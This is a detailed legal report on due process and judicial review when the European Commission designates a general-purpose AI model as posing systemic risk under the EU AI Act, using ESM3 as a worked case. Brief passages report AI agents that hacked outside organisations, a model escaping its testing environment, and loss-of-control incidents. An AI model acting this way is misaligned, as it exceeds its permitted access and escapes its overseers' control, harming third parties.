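# Due process and judicial review when the EU designates an AI model as posing systemic risk

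## What a designation does and who decides it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems according to what people use them for, so software for screening job applicants carries heavier duties than a spam filter. One chapter instead regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. It has a stricter tier for models that pose "systemic risk". A model normally enters that tier because its developer trained it with a very large amount of computation. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also put a particular model there by an individual decision, called a designation.

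Some designations would rest almost entirely on a computation figure. Others, which this report calls qualitative designations, would rest on the Commission's judgement of what a model can do and how widely people use it. Qualitative designations give the developer far more to dispute, including the evidence and the fairness of the procedure. The AI Act has few rules for such disputes, so most of the rules come from general EU law. Disputes also take time, and the model can stay on the market while its danger remains uncertain.

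### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products (point 63 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). A language model that drafts letters, translates and writes code easily meets this definition, unlike a chess program. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

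High-impact capabilities (point 64) are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of this kind. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever someone releases a better model, and on a literal reading an older model could fall below it without changing.

A systemic risk (point 65) is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the chain of businesses that use the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The relevant recitals in the Act's explanatory preamble, reprinted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* page, give examples such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure,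 and models that copy themselves or train other models.

This definition fits awkwardly with the power to designate. Article 51(1)(b) covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the high-impact kind, which suggests that impact alone is enough. Yet a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a very popular but mediocre model could use this mismatch to contest a designation. The Commission could reply by citing Recital 111, which treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. In a question-and-answer document, the Commission also describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact". The Commission's position is probably stronger, but the question is unsettled.

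In practice, a fixed number stands in for the relative test. Under Article 51(2), on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. For this compute presumption, Recital 111 counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose.

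A fixed threshold covers models that have fallen well behind the frontier as it advances, and it misses models that reach the frontier with less computation. To address this, the Act lets the provider of a model above the threshold argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. The Commission must also adjust the threshold, through secondary legislation called delegated acts, when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

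### What changes for the provider

A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's FAQ lists the basic duties of all providers of general-purpose models, who must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

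Classification as a systemic-risk model adds duties under Article 55. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means that it justifies to the Commission.

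Classification also removes exemptions. Providers of free and open-source models normally don't have to prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream businesses or appoint an EU representative, but they lose this exemption if their model poses systemic risk. The mitigation duty is also difficult for them to meet, since they cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. A second exemption covers models that a company builds into its own systems for purely internal processes. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such use may not count as placing a model on the market, but only if it is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a systemic-risk model.

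The duties start as soon as a model meets either of the legal conditions, and Article 52 has no transition period for a newly designated model. However, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so designating one of those models in December 2026 would have little immediate effect.

A designation itself carries no penalty, but the provider can be fined if it later breaks the rules. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million figure therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for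 breaching the model rules, or for failing to supply documents, carry out measures the Commission has requested, or give it access to the model for an evaluation.

### The routes into the systemic-risk rules

The process ordinarily begins when the provider notifies the European Commission. Article 52, as shown on the Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to do this within two weeks after its model meets the condition of high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run finishes. The provider may include arguments that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk.

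Sending those arguments does not appear to delay the extra duties. According to the European Commission, if it accepts the arguments, the duties stop applying from the moment it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

Providers must notify the Commission if a model has high-impact capabilities, and the compute presumption is only one way of establishing them. Read literally, the text therefore also requires notification for a model that matches the frontier but was trained with less than 10^25 operations. The FAQ, however, calls this whole condition the "compute threshold condition" and ties notification to the threshold, which suggests that the Commission does not expect such notifications.

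If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission may designate it once it becomes aware of it. This route gives providers the fewest procedural protections. Article 52 provides for counter-arguments as part of a notification, and it gives the right to request a reassessment only after a qualitative designation. On its face, the article therefore gives neither right to a provider whose model is designated this way.

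The remaining route is qualitative designation, which the Commission may pursue on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the scientific panel. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII, such as data, autonomy and number of users. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so no single score is decisive. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model, so it is also free not to.

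The Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts for renewable terms of 24 months, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Most of them work in academia. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. Article 52(4), however, refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. This probably matters little, because the Commission could use the evidence from any other alert to act on its own initiative.

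| Route | Legal basis | What the provider must show | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies | Articles 51(1)(a), 51(2) and 52(1) to (3) | That the model meets the condition; to escape the rules, that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk | Nothing at the outset; if it rejects the provider's arguments, why they fall short |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates | Article 52(1), last sentence | Nothing under Article 52, though it would in practice want to rebut the compute presumption | That the model presents systemic risks; proof of more than 10^25 operations probably goes most of the way |
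| Qualitative designation on the Commission's own initiative | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | Nothing beforehand; new reasons if it later requests a reassessment | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, on an overall assessment of the Annex XIII criteria |
| Qualitative designation after a qualified alert | Articles 51(1)(b), 52(4) and 90 | As for own-initiative designation | As for own-initiative designation; the panel's reason to suspect starts the process and does not replace the Commission's own findings |

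The provider bears the burden of proof when its model is above the threshold, and uncertainty counts against the provider. For models below the threshold, the burden falls on the Commission, which must rely on evidence much less precise than a count of operations.

### Who decides, and who defends the decision in court

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, not a separate regulator. Article 3(47) defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The office may investigate a model and draft the decision, but the Commission makes the designation, and a provider that wants to overturn it has to sue the Commission. National authorities have no parallel power. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models.

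The lawsuit is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in which a company asks the EU courts to cancel a decision. The General Court hears the case first. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Both courts are part of one institution, the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The provider's procedural rights come largely from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission even where the AI Act has no matching rule. Article 41 guarantees good administration, which includes the right to be heard before an adverse individual decision, the right of access to one's file, and the authority's duty to give reasons. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court.

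### The position in December 2026

The Commission has had enforcement powers over model providers for four months. The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission spent the first year offering collaboration and could enforce the rules, including through fines, only from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The scientific panel has had the power to issue alerts since the same day (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 90*).

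No qualitative designation or qualified alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents of loss of control over models, but mentions no alert. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is less certain whether a public list exists. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to its guidelines on the scope of the duties but not to a list, which suggests that none has been published but does not prove it.

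Parliament and Council left the designation procedure unchanged when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), took effect on 27 July. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not amend Articles 51, 52, 90, 94 or 101, or Annex XIII. Its new Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office detailed powers over certain AI systems, meaning the products built on models, and give the companies concerned an express right of access to the file. Model providers still have only Article 94 for their general procedural rights, a single sentence that applies a provision from a 2019 regulation on product surveillance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*).

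The enforcement news so far concerns compliance. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission does not need to designate the companies' models before examining whether they fulfilled their systemic-risk duties. Both companies' leading models were almost certainly trained with far more than 10^25 operations, so the duties already apply to those on the market.

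One legal question in that affair could return in a dispute over a designation. Euronews noted doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The exclusion for research and development in Article 3(63) is the obvious basis for saying that it does not, and the Commission cannot designate a model outside the definition. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page shows. This helps the Commission much more with a model already on the market than with one that has never left the laboratory.

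## What the Commission must prove and with what evidence

To make a qualitative designation, the Commission must show that a model is general-purpose and that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act is unclear on whether the Commission must also show separately that the model poses a systemic risk. It sets no standard of proof.

The Commission has published no designation, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue for one in detail in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They ask whether the Commission could designate ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. They want the systemic-risk duties to cover ESM3 because it might help someone make a biological weapon, but they conclude that the Act doesn't appear to regulate it meaningfully at present. Their paper contains most of what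 an official would put in a designation file, but it also has several weaknesses that the company's lawyers would look for.

ESM3 works with a protein's sequence of amino acids, its three-dimensional structure and its function. The user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, so a researcher can screen thousands of candidate proteins on a computer before making any of them in a laboratory. It has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the smallest, ESM3-Open. Users access the two larger versions through an online interface with safety filters. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024, so a designation now would have little practical effect before August 2027.

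### Is ESM3 general-purpose at all?

ESM3 clearly meets one part of the definition, since other software can build on it, for example to screen mutations or pass candidate proteins to a laboratory. It is less clear whether ESM3 has "significant generality" and can perform a "wide range of distinct tasks". It can generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given shape and label a protein's function. These tasks differ, but they all concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether variety within one field is enough.

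The Commission's best argument comes from Recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Even ESM3-Open is large enough. However, a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot replace it. Taken literally, Recital 98 would also make a billion-parameter weather model general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 99's main examples are models that handle text, audio, images or video.

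The Commission's own 2025 guidelines are a bigger obstacle. Besides 10^23 training operations, their indicative test requires that a model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality (type of input and output) gives it such a wide range of capabilities. The guidelines' examples of models outside the definition include ones for chess, weather patterns and "physical systems".

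ESM3 doesn't generate language. Qureshi and colleagues say it doesn't take human language as input either, though they also say a user can prompt it with keywords about a protein's function. This helps the Commission a little, but accepting keywords falls far short of generating language.

The paper's computation figure also looks wrong. The paper states that EvolutionaryScale trained the smallest version with 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens, or units of training data. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, one pass through the data would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so the company would have needed about 165 passes to reach the stated figure. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only two or three, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that version.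 ESM3-Open is therefore probably below the guidelines' computation level as well.

Qureshi and colleagues base their case on ESM3-Open because a malicious user could easily copy it, but the large computation figure belongs to a different version, which has safety filters. A provider would ask which model the Commission is designating, and would object to any file that combined the accessibility of one with the scale of the other.

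The guidelines don't bind the courts. They state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively and that a case-by-case assessment is always necessary. Still, EU courts generally expect an institution to follow its published guidelines or justify departing from them. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding a test to the guidelines for generality within a specialised domain. If the Commission did this before designating ESM3, it would remove EvolutionaryScale's easiest objection, though the company could still argue that the new test goes beyond the Act. Under the current guidelines, EvolutionaryScale would probably win on this point, which would end the case.

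The Commission would have an easier start with a chatbot model trained using, say, 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Nobody would seriously dispute that it is a general-purpose model, so the argument would begin with whether it meets the equivalence test.

### Equivalent to what?

The equivalence test refers to point (a) of Article 51(1), which mentions high-impact capabilities but not impact itself, so the Act sets no specific benchmark for a model's impact. The test is probably best read as requiring an impact similar to that of a model with high-impact capabilities.

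The Act doesn't define "equivalent" either. A model could match the most advanced models in every field, or only in one dangerous field. ESM3 is an extreme case, since it may well outperform a leading chatbot at designing proteins but cannot write an email. The Commission could argue that one sufficiently dangerous capability is enough, because the risk comes from that capability. The company would reply that high-impact capabilities are defined as those of the most advanced *general-purpose* models, and that a narrow strength doesn't make a model equivalent to them.

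Annex XIII gives the Commission some support for comparing ESM3 with other protein models. It mentions state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality and lists biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input and output, so the legislators evidently expected some comparisons within a modality. But the Act sets no threshold for protein models. Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts. If it instead set a threshold for the first time in the designation, the company would argue that the Commission had invented a test for one firm.

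In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the whole comparison. They argue that Annex XIII, despite its broader list of factors, is still tied to a definition based on "the most advanced" models. They think an ordinary model can also cause systemic harm if hundreds of applications depend on it, because an error in the model then appears in all of them at once. This is a good policy argument for giving "impact" its own meaning, but the provider of a popular, unexceptional model could cite their reading of the current law against the Commission.

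### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission "shall take into account" the Annex XIII criteria, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. It must therefore consider all seven.

| Criterion | Evidence the Commission could use | How a provider could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Technical documentation; published model files | Size is a poor guide to ability, and some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time |
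| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Token counts; the public summary of training content | A token count doesn't measure quality, and repeated data inflates it |
| (c) Training computation | The provider's records; estimates from cost, time or energy use | Outside estimates can be several times too high, and a figure below 10^25 suggests a weaker model |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Documentation; comparison with leading models of the same type | The Act has no official threshold for each type |
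| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks without extra training, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Published scores; studies by outside researchers; the AI Office's own tests | Scores depend on the test set-up, and a test may not resemble real use |
| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Customer lists and account data | Some accounts are dormant, and some businesses use another company's product built on the model |
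| (g) Number of registered end-users | Account data | Many users try a model once, and people who download it may never register |

Criteria (a) to (c) measure what went into a model. Below the computation threshold, they will often favour the provider, who can point to larger models that the Commission has not designated. ESM3-Open, a protein model, is far smaller than current chatbots, for example. The Commission would have to argue that modelling proteins takes fewer parameters than modelling human language, which is plausible but needs expert evidence.

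Criteria (d) and (e) suit an ESM3 file better. Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. The model's own developers wrote that work, so the company could hardly dismiss it, but it could argue that protein design has advanced since 2024. The file would contain almost no evidence of autonomy, because ESM3 answers prompts and doesn't plan or act by itself.

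The paper has no user figures for criteria (f) and (g). A specialist laboratory tool would probably have difficulty reaching 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That threshold is low for an office chatbot, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. The chatbot's provider would stress that the presumption triggered at that threshold concerns only one of seven criteria and doesn't by itself establish that the model's impact is equivalent to that of frontier models.

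### Does systemic risk need separate proof?

Article 51(1) classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it meets any listed condition, including equivalence. On this reading, the Commission need only prove equivalence. The opening words of Annex XIII support that reading by presenting the criteria as a way of determining equivalence, and none of the criteria measures harm directly.

Article 52 suggests that equivalent capabilities are not enough for designation. In the European Commission's text, the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks", and a later reassessment concerns whether the model can still be considered to present them. More importantly, the right to argue that a model above the computation threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk would make no sense if capability and risk were the same thing. Article 52 gives no such right before a qualitative designation.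 If equivalent capabilities were enough, the provider of a smaller model would therefore have fewer ways to avoid designation than the provider of a frontier model, which is hard to justify.

The text of Article 51 probably favours the Commission slightly, but the argument from unequal treatment is serious. A careful Commission would avoid the dispute by making a separate finding on risk. It wouldn't have to wait for an accident, because the definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm.

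Qureshi and colleagues don't separate the two questions. They treat ESM3's possible help with biological weapons as its high-impact capability, although most of their evidence concerns risk and doesn't compare ESM3 with the most advanced models. They use a "biorisk chain" that divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.

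The reasoning has some force. If an attack succeeds only when every step does, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If ESM3 made each of the four steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), even though no single step had become easy.

But the 1.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, that they worked from ESM3's documentation, and that their chain compresses obstacles such as obtaining materials and laboratory access. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale would add that it kept sequences of concern, including viral ones, out of the open model's training data, and that an attacker could use other protein tools anyway.

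A controlled trial would be much better evidence. The Commission could have one group of biologists do harmless stand-in tasks with ESM3 and another group do them with the best alternatives, then compare the results. Such a trial would probably take months, and a small one could easily miss a modest effect. With only the paper's evidence, the Commission could show that the danger is conceivable but would struggle to show that it is reasonably foreseeable.

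### Qualified alerts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the scientific panel's members for a qualified alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however many take part. The regulation also requires the panel to adopt voting rules that include a "silence procedure", in which members normally count as agreeing unless they object. If the panel used this procedure for an alert, the provider would want to know how many experts had actively agreed.

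The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information first, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. The Office then decides whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider, and otherwise closes the alert. Designation isn't one of these options, so an alert leads first to an investigation, and the Act sets no deadline for any designation that follows.

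An alert's weight as evidence depends mostly on the facts attached to it, because the panel needs only a "reason to suspect" to issue one. An alert about ESM3 might draw on the biorisk chain. One panel member, Cassidy Nelson, co-wrote the 2020 risk-chain study that Qureshi and colleagues build on. An objection to Nelson's participation would probably fail, because the panel's independence rules deal with ties to AI providers, but the company could fairly ask for evidence from outside the risk-chain framework.

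The scientific panel has only begun to work on the subject. On 23 November it discussed the scope of its initial work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Requests for information

The provider has the best records of a model's training, testing and users. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation that providers must keep, as well as additional information needed to assess their compliance with the Act. Whether a model should be designated is a separate question from whether its provider has complied, but the Commission could connect the two by asking whether the provider should have notified it of a model with high-impact capabilities. EvolutionaryScale would answer that Article 91 covers only providers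 of general-purpose models, and it disputes that its model is general-purpose.

There is a less obvious route through the scientific panel. The Commission may issue a request on the panel's behalf when the panel needs information for its tasks, and those tasks include advice on classification. This route doesn't depend on assessing compliance, so it fits a possible designation better. It is also more cumbersome:

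- The panel's rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, needs authorisation from at least a third of the members, currently 20.
- The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the work and that the request goes no further than necessary.
- Only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors may see the answers, and only for a limited time.

A drafting slip in Article 91(3) could cause a small dispute. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but Article 68(2) contains the criteria for choosing experts. The implementing regulation refers to Article 68(3) instead. A court would probably correct the slip by interpretation.

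The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply.

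All of this concerned compliance, and there is no sign that the Commission asked whether a model below the threshold should be classed with those above it. Some answers, such as those on how outsiders tested a model, could still be useful in a designation file. A provider could object to this reuse because each request must state its legal basis and purpose.

### Can the Commission test a model before classifying it?

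The most important question is what the model can do, and documents can leave it open. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess the provider's compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

Read literally, that last phrase would create a circular problem for models that can enter the category only through a qualitative designation. The Commission would need an evaluation to justify designating such a model, but couldn't evaluate it until it had been designated. Other models enter the category automatically because of their high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could investigate one of those even if nobody had declared it.

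The compliance ground offers a way around this, again through the duty to notify. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes that duty as applying when providers know they are developing "one of the most advanced models", without mentioning computation. If the AI Office can't tell from the documents whether a model is that advanced, it could say that it needs to test the model. That argument is reasonable for a strong chatbot model just below the threshold, but for ESM3 it would look like a pretext, since hardly anyone would expect its developer to have notified the Commission.

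The Commission has a much stronger basis for investigating whether a model should be classified if the panel has issued an alert that the model may meet the conditions. After such an alert, Article 90 lets the Commission use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which in that case is whether the model belongs in the category. The provider would reply that each power keeps its own limits. The Commission probably has the better argument, because otherwise it could receive an alert about classification and have no proper means of checking it.

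The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) doesn't resolve the question, but it allows access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure. This access may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests. That protects the evaluation from interference, but the provider may then know little about the tests unless the Commission discloses them before deciding.

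Officials can still use a model as any member of the public can. They could download ESM3-Open and test it without invoking Article 92. They would need their Article 92 powers mainly to test what the larger versions can do without the safety filters.

### Why test results leave room for argument

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, and the score depends partly on how the test is run. In 2022, Google researchers raised a language model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% without changing the model, by putting worked reasoning into the prompt. Tools, extra attempts and longer computing time can have similar effects. If the Commission tests a model with a careful set-up and compares the result with a rival's published score, the provider will say that the comparison is unfair. If it uses a simple set-up for both, it may miss what a determined user could achieve.

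Small samples also make comparisons between models imprecise. Suppose a model answers 76% of 200 questions correctly and the leading model answers 82%. The standard error of the six-point gap is about four points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a two-point lead for the weaker-looking model to a 14-point deficit. The Commission couldn't conclude from this that the models are equivalent, because a sample this small could miss a real difference. To show equivalence, it would first have to decide how large a gap it will tolerate, which the Act doesn't specify.

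Some capabilities also appear only after release. A user with the weights of ESM3-Open could train it further on the viral sequences that its developer, EvolutionaryScale, left out, or connect it to a chatbot that plans experiments. EvolutionaryScale would say that the Commission must judge the model as released. The Commission could answer that Annex XIII expressly includes adaptability and access to tools. That answer seems right for cheap, predictable changes, but it is less convincing when the extra capability comes mostly from someone else's data or model.

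The models used for comparison may change during an evaluation. If an evaluation begins in spring and leads to a decision in autumn, several companies may have released better models in the meantime, so a result that once showed equivalence no longer does. The provider would insist on a comparison with the frontier on the date of the decision. But it shouldn't be able to escape designation by pointing to stronger systems that other laboratories haven't released, because the definition excludes research models not yet on the market.

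The AI Office is still working on its methods. It has asked experts for input on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude on such technical questions, but its case would be stronger if it fixed the benchmark, the set-up and the acceptable gap before seeing the results.

### What the Commission may infer from missing data

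A provider may not have the figures the Commission needs. The General Court dealt with this problem in *Zalando v Commission* (T-348/23), a case about the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had designated the fashion retailer Zalando's site as a very large online platform, a category for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers use its site, but only the part for other sellers counted as an online platform. Zalando estimated the relevant audience at about 30 million from the value of those sellers' sales. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people.

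The court accepted the higher number, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). The test was how many people had been exposed to the other sellers' information, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando couldn't separate the visitors who had seen that information from those who hadn't. Some products had a single page for all sellers, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing details such as the size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as exposed.

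This reasoning applies fairly well to the user numbers in Annex XIII. If a provider had 14,000 registered business customers and couldn't say which of them were in the EU, the Commission might count them all towards the 10,000 that triggers the presumption. The provider would have a better defence than Zalando if its service was worldwide, because many of those customers would obviously be outside the EU. The Commission would face a different problem with ESM3-Open, because a download count doesn't show how many registered business users the model has, if any.

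The judgment is much less useful for proving capability. In Zalando's case, the Commission knew the total audience and had to decide how much of it to count. If EvolutionaryScale has never tested whether ESM3 can help to alter a virus, the Commission has no comparable figure to start from, and the lack of a test is not evidence that the model can help. The Commission would have to run the test itself, and it could start by downloading the open version.

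## Hearing the provider before the decision

Article 52(4), the legal basis for a qualitative designation, doesn't require the Commission to hear the provider first. In the European Commission's text, the provider's only express chance to object is to request a reassessment under paragraph 5, no sooner than six months after the decision. The recital on designation, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, doesn't mention a hearing either.

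Under Article 101(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard before imposing a fine. Article 52(4) contains no such requirement, but the Charter's right to be heard applies anyway, so an argument that the legislators left the hearing out on purpose would probably fail. It is less clear how long the provider gets to reply and how much of the evidence it can see.

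### Detailed rules, but only for tests and fines

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 contains the fullest hearing rules for model providers. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 1 limits the regulation to model evaluations and to proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission had little room to go further, because it based the regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which authorise rules only on those subjects.

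A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, with up to 4,700 characters per page, or nearly 40,000 words in total. Annexes that only supply evidence don't count towards the limit. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

The provider can also ask for access to the file once it has the preliminary findings. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may also see the other documents unredacted, but they can't show them to the provider. These advisers can't be employees of the provider, and they must tell the Commission if they join it or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years afterwards.

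The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers if disclosure would harm whoever submitted it more than it would help the defence. It can also hand over redacted documents instead of arranging full access for the advisers, to avoid disproportionate delay. Access does not extend to internal documents and correspondence of the Commission and the scientific panel.

By their own terms, none of these guarantees applies to a designation. But if the Commission tests a model under Article 92 before designating it, the request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, according to the European Commission's text of that article. The implementing regulation also lets the provider object to an outside expert who lacks independence or the required expertise, though its rules on evaluations give the provider no right to see the results or comment on them.

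It is less clear whether Article 13 of the European Commission's implementing regulation applies to designation. Its wording covers any time limit that the Commission sets under the AI Act, which would include one in a designation procedure, but Article 1 suggests that the regulation as a whole doesn't apply there. Where Article 13 applies, the Commission must consider both the right to be heard and the need to move quickly, and may extend a deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. Whether it covers designation makes little difference, since the Charter also requires a workable deadline.

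The lack of these rules also inconveniences the Commission. In a designation procedure, it has no preset page limit, no express right to disregard late evidence and no standard terms for showing documents to outside experts. It could solve most of these problems by offering the provider the terms that apply to fines. A provider that had received all the guarantees in those terms would have trouble persuading a court that the procedure was unfair.

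### Does Article 94 cover designation?

Article 94 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under Article 18, a national product-surveillance authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to comment before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did. The authority must also state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order", communicate the decision without delay, and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it.

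These rules apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), so the Commission takes the place of the national authority. Where Article 18 refers to remedies under national law, the Commission would have to tell the provider about the action for annulment in the EU courts.

The case against applying Article 94 to designations rests mostly on the layout of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* page lists Article 94 with Articles 88 to 93 under a heading about supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring. The rules on designation are in a different chapter, on the classification of models. Recital 164 also introduces the Article 18 rights after describing how the AI Office investigates infringements and requests measures from providers. On this view, Article 94 doesn't cover designation because it protects companies that may have broken the rules, and designation only decides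 which rules apply.

The wording favours the provider. Article 94 applies to providers of general-purpose models without naming any type of decision, and it gives way only to more specific procedural rights "provided for in this Regulation", meaning anywhere in the Act. Article 52 contains no such right before a qualitative designation. Article 52(5) calls the outcome a "designation decision", which fits easily within Article 18's phrase "measure, decision or order". Recital 164 presents the Article 18 rights as a safeguard to be added "where needed" to those in the Act, and a provider would argue they are most needed where the Act gives it no procedural rights of its own.

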